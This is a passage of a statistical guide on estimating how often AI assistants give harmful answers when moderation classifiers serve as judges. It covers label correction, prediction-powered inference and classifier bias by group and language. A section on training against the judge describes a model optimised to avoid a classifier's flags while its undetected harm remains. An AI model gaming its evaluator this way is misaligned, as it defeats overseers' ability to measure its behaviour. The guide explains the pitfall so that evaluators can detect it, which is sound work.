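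A team using this method should therefore collect most of its labels on harmless answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for the split, which for A comes to about eight harmless answers for each harmful one. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges and uses the flag rate in place of the harm rate. Since A's flag rate is twice its harm rate, minimising the variance directly gives a ratio closer to twenty to one.

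Simulation is an easier way to get an interval for the difference between two models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on randomly redrawn data. For A and B, each round would go like this:

1. Draw 10,000 prompts at random from the original 10,000, with repeats allowed, and keep A's and B's answers to each prompt together.
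2. Redraw each assistant's labelled answers in the same way and recalculate its *f* and *m*.
3. Apply the formula to both assistants and record the difference.

After 10,000 rounds, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded differences. Skipping step 2 would treat *f* and *m* as known exactly and make the interval far too narrow.

### Negative harm rates

If *f* is 2.87%, the top of its interval, B's estimated harm rate is −0.7%. The estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than *f*, because the service flagged fewer answers than we would expect it to flag by mistake alone.

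The two common causes are chance and measuring *f* on the wrong kind of text. Here the interval for *f* includes B's flag rate of 2.4%, so chance could explain the result, and the data are compatible with a harm rate of zero or a little above. If *f* had instead come from another model's answers, and the service had wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, the interval for *f* would be about 3.7% to 6.3%. No harm rate could then produce B's 2.4%, and the team should discard that *f*.

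Very small labelled samples often cause negative estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the audit had only three labelled examples of items missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. That is reasonable for a single published figure, but the team should subtract or average the original values before replacing any. Replacing negative values with zero can only raise an estimate, so an average of several such figures will be too high.

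### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine verdicts with a few human labels and doesn't need *f* or *m*. The team labels a random sample of *n* answers and has only the service's verdicts for the other *N*. Write *y* = 1 if people call an answer harmful and *ŷ* = 1 if the service flags it, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

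$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

The first term is the flag rate on the unlabelled answers. The second is the average correction to the service's verdicts, based on the human labels.

Suppose the team labels a random 1,000 of B's answers. People find 9 harmful answers and the service flags 25, so the correction is (9 − 25) / 1,000, or −1.6 percentage points. The service flagged 215 of the remaining 9,000 answers, or 2.4%. Adding the correction gives B an estimated harm rate of about 0.8%.

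The estimate is right on average however biased the service is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers in question and the human labels are correct. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of this method also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team breaks that condition if it keeps labelling until B looks better than A.

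*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is safer than PPI when the labelled set has a different harm rate from the answers under test, as a benchmark in which half the answers are harmful would. PPI is then biased, but Rogan–Gladen is not, provided *f* and *m* are the same in both sets. This is a strong assumption, because a change of source that alters the harm rate will often alter the error rates too.

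When the labels are a random sample of the model's own answers, PPI is the better of the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples its variance is lower for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also studied PPI++, a later version that gives the service's verdicts a weight *λ*:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}}=h+\lambda\,(r_N-r_n)$$

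Here *h* is the share of the labelled answers that people call harmful, *r<sub>n</sub>* is the service's flag rate on those same answers, and *r<sub>N</sub>* is its flag rate on the unlabelled ones. With *λ* = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it is *h*. The estimate is unbiased for any *λ* fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), so the team can choose the value that gives the lowest variance.

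The table applies the variance formulas to A, with 1,000 random labels, 9,000 unlabelled answers, *f* = 2% and *m* = 30%.

| Method | 95% margin on A's harm rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.46 points |
| PPI | ±1.02 points |
| Human labels only | ±0.75 points |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* (about 0.3) | ±0.66 points |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the service. Among 1,000 of A's answers, about 15 are harmful, but the service makes about 24 errors, and the correction has to estimate their effect from the same 1,000 labels.

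### How many labels the service saves

Even PPI++ saves little here. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with random sampling and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the service's verdicts and the human labels. For A, *ρ*² is about 0.23, so 1,000 labels can do the work of at most 1,300.

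They also proved that the factor is at most 2 when the judge's rate of agreement with people is lower than the tested model's score. This applies to A, because the service judges 97.5% of A's answers correctly and 98.5% of them are harmless. In their experiments with language models as judges, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

With few labels, PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone, because the team must also use those labels to estimate how well the service's verdicts track them, which determines the best *λ*. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between verdicts and labels is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. A's correlation is 0.48, but rare harm doesn't follow a bell curve. A random sample of 50 of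 A's answers has a nearly even chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the labels contain no information about the correlation.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that the usual PPI++ interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, although the correlation was 0.81. To correct this, they choose *λ* on one half of the labels, calculate the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

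Tests on real chatbot comparisons are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair and two language models as judges. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ narrowed them to between 0.27 and 0.30. But by the standard formula, the human labels alone would have given widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added no precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on similar data and found none for which the Rogan–Gladen estimate would beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the estimate to beat them.

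Using the scores instead of the flags may help, since a flag treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's full probabilities can change how much its verdicts help, and Dorner and colleagues got consistent gains from doing so. For A, replacing flags with the three score bands from the reliability diagram gives only a small gain, raising the maximum factor from 1.29 to 1.33.

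The team gains much more by using the flags to decide what to label. It labelled all 300 of A's flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest, then estimated the harm rate in each group separately. Those 1,300 labels give a margin of about ±0.5 points. Labelling randomly chosen answers would take about 2,600 labels to reach the same margin. The limits that Dorner and colleagues proved assume uniform random sampling, so they don't rule out this gain.

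If the team does the same for B, it can compare the two assistants. Suppose people judge 41 of B's 240 flagged answers harmful and find 2 harmful answers in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers among those flagged | 103 of 300 | 41 of 240 |
| Harmful answers in 1,000 unflagged | 5 | 2 |
| Estimated harm rate | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 95% interval for these answers | 1.2% to 2.2% | 0.4% to 1.1% |

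The intervals don't overlap, so the team can say that A gave more harmful answers than B, by its own definition of harm. The comparison took 2,540 labels. A team that labelled a random sample of answers without using the service would need about 2,050 labels per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size, and PPI++ would lower that to about 1,650 at best. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for calculating these numbers before labelling starts.

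Whichever method the team uses, it should publish the raw flag rates next to the corrected ones, name the correction, and give each assistant's *f* and *m* with intervals. Fiedler recommends much the same in a checklist for reports, and adds that a team should weaken its claim when the error rates look unstable, instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

### Measures that take the worst of several answers

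Toxicity probability, which counts a prompt as toxic if any of its answers gets a flag, gives the service several chances to make a mistake. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a prompt with *k* harmless answers gets at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With 25 answers and a false-alarm rate *f* of 2%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40%. A model that never wrote anything harmful would therefore have a toxicity probability of 0.40. The calculation also magnifies small differences in *f*. Two harmless models with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 2.3% would get 35% and 44%, which looks like a real difference in safety.

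Misses become less common, because a prompt with one harmful answer can still get a flag for one of the other 24. The service would miss such a prompt about 18% of the time, compared with 30% for a single harmful answer. But the extra false alarms outweigh this. For telling prompts with one harmful answer from prompts with none, 1 − *m* − *f* falls from 0.68 to 0.42, so correcting the rate would magnify errors more than before.

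Real false alarms cluster on certain prompts instead of occurring independently. If someone asks about mixing bleach and vinegar, all 25 answers may mention poisonous gas, and the service may flag most of them. Clustering brings the share of harmless prompts with at least one false alarm below 40%, and the share could be as low as 2% if the service always flagged all 25 answers or none. The team can't calculate the true share from *f*, so it has to take a random sample of prompts, label all 25 answers to each, and count how often the service flags a prompt whose answers are all harmless. With 100 prompts, that means reading 2,500 answers.

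## Errors that differ by social group, dialect and language

Assistant A's false-alarm rate of 2% is an average over all its harmless answers, and the service may wrongly flag some kinds of answer much more often than others. If a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the harmless answers belongs to kind *k*, and the service flags a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of those, then

$$f=\sum_k w_k f_k$$

The overall *f* therefore changes whenever the mix of answers changes, even if the service and the harm rate stay the same.

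Suppose the service wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers that name a minority group and 1.5% of other harmless answers. A names such a group in 6% of its answers, which gives the *f* of 2.0% used earlier. A's developer then updates A to use more varied examples, such as a Muslim or gay baker in a maths problem, and 18% of its answers now name a minority group. This raises *f* to 3.0% and A's flags from about 300 to about 400. A team that corrected the new flag rate with the old *f* would report that A's harm rate had doubled from 1.5% to 3.0%, although A is no more harmful than before.

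A service that misses harmful answers more often in some languages can make one of two equally safe assistants look safer. Suppose assistants A and B both give harmful answers 1.5% of the time, and 3,000 of the 10,000 prompts are in Swahili. A always answers in English, while B answers in the language of the prompt. The service has its usual error rates in English, but in Swahili it misses 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. A gets about 300 flags and B about 235. This gap is close to the one the team started with, and it comes entirely from the choice of language.

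### Five services and five million queries

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences in five commercial services, using about five million queries between March and August 2024. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator (a separate product from Azure AI Content Safety), OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. OpenAI was still using an older, text-only model at the time.

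All four datasets were in English and had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly open abuse. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, sarcasm or hints instead of slurs. People wrote the texts in SBIC, and a language model generated much of ToxiGen. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate, in per cent.

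| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | unclear |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

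OpenAI's last cell is unclear because the published error rates, 5.6% and 33.2%, don't fit the published accuracy of 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit by three of the same researchers (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), gives 33.2% and 56.0% for what seems to be the same test. The audit's 33.2% may have a misplaced decimal point. Rates of about 3.3% and 56% would fit the published accuracy and put OpenAI in line with the other services, but this is only a guess.

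Most of the services missed far more implicit hate than open abuse. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but 75% of those in ToxiGen. Its good result on Civil Comments is weaker evidence of accuracy because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon trained on it too.

The errors also varied by group. Of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, 200 were harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The researchers also measured how often each service scored a hateful text above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's result was 87% for texts about Latino people but 72% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Perspective did better, at 98% and 86%, but had a similar gap.

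### Swapping one word

A service can have different error rates for two groups even if it treats them the same, because one group's texts may be harder to judge. *Lost in Moderation* therefore includes a second test, in which the researchers changed only the name of the group. They paired 34 terms with counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and compared the scores of the two versions of each text. The test used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

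"Being Muslim is fun" got an average score of 0.42 across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". The largest differences were for LGBTQIA+ terms and appeared in every service. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, while the label "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The template sentences averaged five words, and 85% of the real posts were hateful, so neither set closely resembles helpful answers from an assistant.

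The researchers then used SHAP to find which words caused the errors. SHAP hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" contributed most to many of the false alarms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to misses. This fits the error rates in the table, since a service that relies on group names and insults will have trouble with hate that contains neither.

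Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false alarms, descriptions of hateful views or events made up 9% to 35%, and counterspeech made up 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, ranged from none at Google and Perspective to 10% at OpenAI. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counterspeech. The two researchers also judged that 13% of Perspective's false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were in fact hateful, so the false-alarm rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

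### Flag gaps and polite rewrites

Another way to look for bias is to compare how often a service flags comments about two groups. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, did this for OpenAI's service, Perspective, Google's Natural Language API and a service from the company Clarifai. Their main measure is called demographic parity:

$$\text{gap}=\bigl|P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{minority})-P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{majority})\bigr|$$

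On comments from Jigsaw's public data, OpenAI's gap was 0.03 for kinds of disability, 0.05 for ethnicity, 0.07 for gender and 0.13 for sexual orientation. OpenAI had the largest gaps overall and Google the smallest.

This measure doesn't account for whether the flags are right. If commenters abuse gay people more than straight people, a perfect classifier will show a gap between the two groups. Random verdicts would show no gap, and Achara and Chhabra use them as their example of a fair classifier. Their second measure compares only negative comments about each group, which helps a little, but those comments can still differ in how abusive they are. Google's small gaps are therefore no reason to choose its API as a judge, given that it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets above.

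The paper's other experiment may matter more for comparing assistants. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each comment and checked whether the flags changed. "Mr. Ritz is a rude and uncouth man" became "Mr. Ritz is impolite and uncultivated", and all four services stopped flagging the comment. Across the datasets, rewriting changed OpenAI's flag rate by 20 to 32 percentage points and Clarifai's by 5 to 13. Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed any service's flag rate by at most 6.4 points.

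After GPT-3.5 rewrote the Reddit comments that OpenAI had flagged, OpenAI flagged only 35% of them again. Some rewrites were milder, but Achara and Chhabra read 100 rewritten versions of harmful Reddit comments and judged 84 still harmful. An assistant's prose is closer to GPT-3.5's than to an angry commenter's, so a moderation service may also miss a lot of harm in it. If assistant A is blunter than assistant B, A may get more flags for expressing the same contempt.

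### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested how much a verdict depends on the choice of judge. They used templates to build 958,500 hateful English sentences, making the same 7,668 statements about each of 125 groups. They scored the sentences with OpenAI's current moderation model, a similar endpoint from Mistral, Perspective and four general-purpose language models.

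The average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. That range is hard to interpret because the scores aren't on a common scale.

Comparing groups within one system avoids this problem. When the target changed from Christians to "woke people", OpenAI's average score fell from 0.81 to 0.42, Perspective's fell from 0.59 to 0.51, and Mistral's barely changed. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI flags sentences that score about 0.40 or higher, so the average sentence about woke people is borderline, while the average one about Christians is well above that threshold. OpenAI may intend some of this difference, since its hate category covers only protected groups.

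The researchers also scored positive sentences. For those without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. The researchers treat the high score as a false positive, but many evaluators would want a judge to flag the claim that all Klansmen are lovely people.

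Nobody labelled the individual sentences, so the results can't show which system is right. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with people's perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The systems differed least on sexual orientation, race and gender, and most on groups defined by education, class or interests. Teams using different services are therefore more likely to reach different conclusions if their assistants often discuss these latter groups.

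### Dialects and languages

Dialect can affect a score even when a text names no group. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report in their review of Perspective that it disproportionately flagged African-American English, as academic classifiers do. Replacing the service with a language model may not solve this. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could reverse language models' verdicts on hate speech, more often for some ethnicities than for others, though larger models were more robust.

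The best evidence on language concerns German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median toxicity score of 0.075 on Perspective, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. To test whether German speakers' tweets were actually more toxic, the researchers translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. The difference was close to zero for Italian tweets and their translations.

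Because translation software might have softened the insults, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and found similar results. The median difference understates the effect on flags. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would flag about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English. An evaluator who compared the flag rates of a German assistant and an English one could easily mistake this effect of language for a safety problem.

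Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* that Perspective gave a score of 0.10 to an abusive Hindi word followed by "let it go!" and 0.97 to the same sentence with the equivalent English word. The rest of the sentence was in English, as is often the case when Hindi words appear on Indian social media, so the example concerns mixed language more than Hindi itself. The same paper reports a score of 0.74 for "You are a Tamilian!" and 0.17 for "You are a Californian!" Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective, so these scores are out of date, but they show that a service can score abuse too low and harmless text too high within the same country.

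Ghosh and colleagues also asked people in seven countries to rate words that had affected the scores. Nigerian raters found some of the supposedly innocent words more offensive than the researchers had expected. Labelers who don't know a variety of English may therefore miss offensive words in it, leading a team to wrongly conclude that the service made an error by flagging them.

When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in 2024, it reported gains over an older model across 40 languages. Those gains don't show the false-alarm or miss rate in any of the languages, and a large gain is easiest where the older model was very poor. Microsoft is more cautious and says its Foundry evaluators are best used in English.

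Microsoft's definition of hateful and unfair content includes religion, sexual orientation and disability, but the company says in its transparency note that its evaluators do not currently cover these factors, even in English. They cover only some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality. A low defect rate for hate therefore gives little reassurance about how an assistant treats disabled people.

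### Why the cause is hard to trace

Outsiders can measure all these disparities by changing the text and seeing how the score changes. Explaining a disparity usually requires changing something inside the service, such as the training data, which only the vendor can do.

Nogara and colleagues found that a few scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all the German scores. Umlauts did not seem to be the cause, because German tweets without them showed the same pattern and Swedish tweets, which often contain ä and ö, did not. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of these scores, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The pattern suggests a fault in the model, but as outsiders, the researchers could not find out what it was.

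Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labellers' backgrounds, their instructions or the choice of training texts could each explain why Perspective over-flagged dialect, and Jigsaw documented too little to tell these causes apart. SHAP can show that the word "gay" raised a score, but not why. A model could have learned that from mislabelled harmless texts or from accurate labels on a collection where the word appeared mostly in abuse. The first problem requires new labels and the second requires more varied texts, but an evaluator can correct a flag rate without knowing the cause.

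### From human posts to assistants' answers

Most of this evidence comes from human-written posts or very short templates. Errors on reclaimed slurs and dialect probably matter less for an assistant, which rarely uses either unless a user asks for song lyrics or dialogue. Errors on neutral descriptions probably matter more, because assistants routinely explain things like the history of antisemitism or what a hate crime is. Errors on implicit hate may matter more too, since an assistant that expresses a prejudice will usually do it politely.

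There is a little direct evidence. *Lost in Moderation* describes a study by Mahomed and colleagues (2024), who had GPT models write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them, and flagged some genres much more often than others. Some difference between genres is to be expected, since a synopsis of a crime series has to mention the crime.

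Nogara and colleagues scored a set of Wikipedia summaries, which are the closest German test data to an assistant's prose. The German summaries also scored higher than the English ones, but most of the scores were close to zero. The bias might therefore raise an assistant's average score in German without adding many flags at a threshold of 0.5. Published work doesn't show how large the effect would be for A and B, so the team has to test its own assistants' answers.

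### Paired texts and a rule for withholding a comparison

The test can use the same idea as the word swaps.

1. Count how often A and B name each group, and which languages and dialects they answer in. Large differences here show where uneven errors could distort the comparison.
2. Take real answers from both assistants and make a second version of each that differs only in the group, dialect or language. A fluent speaker should write the dialect versions and check the translations. Some pairs should start from the other language, in case translation softens the text.
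3. Have someone discard pairs whose meaning has changed. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" does not survive a swap to "Christians".
4. Score both versions and count the pairs in which only one gets a flag. Keep harmless and harmful answers separate, since the first reveal uneven false alarms and the second uneven misses.

Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the service flags only the version that names the minority group, *c* the number in which it flags only the other version, and *n* the number of pairs. The difference in flag rates and its approximate 95% margin are

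$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad \pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the service flags 30 of 500 harmless pairs only in the minority version and 8 only in the other, *d* is 4.4 percentage points, plus or minus 2.4.

Pairs show whether a word or a language changes the verdict, but they don't give the error rates on the answers an assistant writes. The team needs to measure those rates separately for each language, using labels from fluent speakers. Hartmann and colleagues similarly ask whoever builds Perspective's successor to report separate results for every language and disclose wherever performance falls below a defined threshold, though they don't specify the threshold.

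An evaluator can adopt a stricter rule before seeing the results and withhold the comparison if uneven errors could explain the whole gap. Suppose A names minority groups in 10 percentage points more of its harmless answers than B does. With a *d* of 4.4 points, this adds about 0.44 points to A's flag rate, or as much as 0.68 at the top of the interval. The upper figure exceeds the 0.6-point gap between A and B, so a team with only the flags should not say which assistant is safer.

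The labels the team has already collected for both assistants avoid this problem for the overall harm rates, because they come from each assistant's own mix of answers. But there are too few labels to compare the assistants in every language. If 500 of A's 10,000 answers are in German, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers will include only about 50 German ones. Even if none of the 50 is harmful, the harm rate among A's unflagged German answers could be as high as 7%. The team should report the German result as "not measured" until it has labelled more German answers.

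## When the judge also filters, trains or belongs to the maker of the model

The error rates *f* and *m* apply to answers the service had no part in producing. They can change if the service also screened the answers, helped to train the assistant, or belongs to the assistant's maker. A low flag rate may then reflect that connection more than the assistant's behaviour.

### One classifier as filter and judge

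Many products run a moderation classifier on every answer and replace flagged answers with a standard message. Suppose A's developer adds such a filter, then uses the same classifier at the same threshold to measure what gets through. With a harm rate of 1.5%, *m* = 30% and *f* = 2%, the answers divide as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |
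| The filter blocks | 105 | 197 | 302 |
| Users receive | 45 | 9,653 | 9,698 |
| The same classifier then flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter helps, because the harm rate falls from 1.5% to 45 in 9,698, or about 0.46%. But the measured rate is 0%, since every answer that reaches a user has already passed the test. The harm rate after filtering is

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

and the classifier reports zero whatever the value of *m*. A filter that missed 90% of harmful answers would leave a harm rate of 1.4%, and the report would still be 0%.

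The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct this. Among the delivered answers the miss rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero, so the formula's denominator, 1 − *m* − *f*, is zero. With the old error rates, the formula gives a harm rate of −2.9%.

That impossible figure is a warning, because a flag rate near zero, far below *f*, suggests that a filter had already removed the outputs that would have caused false alarms. Other signs of filtering are hundreds of identical answers and scores that stop abruptly at one value.

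A team that judges with a stricter threshold than it filters with catches some of the harmful answers the filter missed. With A's score bands, filtering at 0.5 and then judging with the same classifier at 0.2 would flag 400 delivered answers, 39 of them harmful. The team would still miss the harmful answers that score below 0.2.

### Counting blocked answers

In a blog post, for example, the developer Fox describes testing applications that answer questions from retrieved documents. The applications used models with Azure's built-in filter on both prompts and answers. Microsoft's tools generated 200 adversarial questions, and the Foundry evaluators graded the responses. When an application returned an error, Fox's script stored the error message as the assistant's answer, and a common response was that the question had violated the filter.

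All 200 responses were rated low or very low for all four harms. Fox counts a blocked answer as very safe. This is reasonable for testing an application, since the user sees nothing harmful, but it means the result measures the model and the filter together.

Fox also compared an OpenAI model on Azure with Llama 3.1 8B running locally. The Azure model again got 100%, while Llama got 97.5% for hate and unfairness (five answers fewer) and 99% for violence (two fewer). Llama apparently ran without Azure's filter, so the filter could account for the whole difference.

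How to count blocked answers depends on the question.

| Question | Harmful answers to count | Divide by | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful is what the model writes? | All, before filtering | Answers written | 1.5% |
| How often does a prompt produce harm that reaches a user? | Those delivered | All prompts | 0.45% |
| How harmful are the answers that users receive? | Those delivered | Answers delivered | 0.46% |

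The last two rates are close for A because the filter blocks only 3% of answers. In an adversarial test they can differ widely. If a filter blocks 120 of 200 answers and 10 of the other 80 are harmful, the rate is 5% of all answers but 12.5% of unblocked answers. Microsoft calculates its defect rate by dividing the number of defects by the size of the whole dataset, so stored filter messages lower the rate.

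The team should report the number of blocks separately and distinguish blocked prompts from blocked answers, because the model writes nothing when the filter stops the prompt. The team also shouldn't treat every blocked answer as harmful, since 197 of A's 302 blocked answers were harmless.

To measure the model itself, an evaluator needs the text from before filtering. OpenAI makes this text fairly easy to get by offering an option to return moderation scores alongside a generated answer. The model still generates normally, and the developer decides what to do with the result. An evaluator can store both the answer and the scores, have people label a sample, and calculate all three rates from one run.

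### Training against the judge

Developers can also use a classifier when training an assistant. They may delete training documents that the classifier flags, or train the assistant to produce answers that get low scores. This reduces the kinds of harm that the classifier detects, but may not reduce others.

Of A's 150 harmful answers, the service catches 105 and misses 45. Suppose training against the service removes 84 of the 105 and none of the 45. A now gives 66 harmful answers, and the service's miss rate rises from 30% to 68%. The flag rate falls from 3.0% to 2.2%. A team that corrects the new flag rate with the old *f* and *m* estimates a harm rate of 0.3%, less than half the true rate of about 0.7%.

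Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained versions of a language model on web text after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They chose Perspective to filter the documents because it most closely matched the measure they would use to grade the models. They also tried filtering the model's outputs and steering it away from toxic text during generation.

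The methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the original model's toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt was 0.44. It fell to 0.17 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.01 when the researchers also filtered the outputs.

They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version. The average human rating of toxicity fell too, so the improvement was real. But after the researchers had applied strong measures to reduce toxicity, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

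False alarms make up a larger share of flags whenever harm becomes rarer, so a rising share does not by itself prove that a model has learned to exploit the judge. In the example above, the precision of A's flags falls from 35% to 10%. If training had removed 84 harmful answers regardless of whether the service could recognise them, precision would still have fallen to 19%. The miss rate distinguishes the two explanations, but human ratings of high-scoring outputs can't measure it.

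In the experiment, models trained on filtered text also became worse at predicting text in general, which toxicity scores don't measure. The decline was greatest for text about marginalised groups and tweets in African-American English. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective scored the continuations of African-American English tweets as more toxic than those of other tweets, even when the model had been trained on filtered text. People rated the two sets of continuations about equally toxic, though with only 100 samples for each.

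Later human checks have been less detailed. *Whispering Experts* (2024) tested AURA, a method that intervenes on a model's neurons, using a toxicity classifier whose scores closely follow Perspective's. People found the continuation with AURA less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest. This is evidence that AURA reduces toxicity, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining flags were false alarms.

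The overlap between training and grading is still common. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes a detoxifier trained on two million texts with toxicity labels from Jigsaw and graded by Perspective. Because Perspective's scores can change over time, the researchers repeated the evaluation with an open-weight classifier and got the same relative results. This check addresses the circularity problem only if the second classifier was trained on different labels.

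Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the whole field. Researchers trained other classifiers and methods of steering language models on Perspective's scores, then tested the results against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. Developers also used it to filter training text for language models, and evaluators used it to grade those models. If Perspective flags harmless text in a dialect, filtering removes that text from the training data, and the loss can't be detected from a later toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues base this account on a literature review and acknowledge that they have not measured how much the circularity amplified errors.

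A team evaluating someone else's assistant may not know how the developer trained it, so the team should ask which classifiers the developer used to select data, reward answers or choose between versions. If the team has an earlier version of the assistant, it can have people label answers from both versions and compare *m*. A large fall in the flag rate with a much smaller fall in the human-labelled harm rate suggests that training has optimised the assistant to avoid the judge's flags.

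### Vendors that grade their own models

Several vendors sell both a language model and a service for judging its answers. According to Microsoft, Foundry uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o model to generate adversarial tests of a customer's application, and another GPT-4o model to grade the responses. If the application also runs on GPT-4o, closely related models generate the tests, the responses and the grades. Microsoft says human reviewers should be part of the process. OpenAI also supplies both the answer and its scores when a customer uses OpenAI's option.

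A vendor that judges its own model has a commercial interest in the result. There is also a technical concern, because language models may favour answers like their own. The simplest test, checking whether a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's, is misleading because those answers may be better. The solution is to compare how different judges score the same answer.

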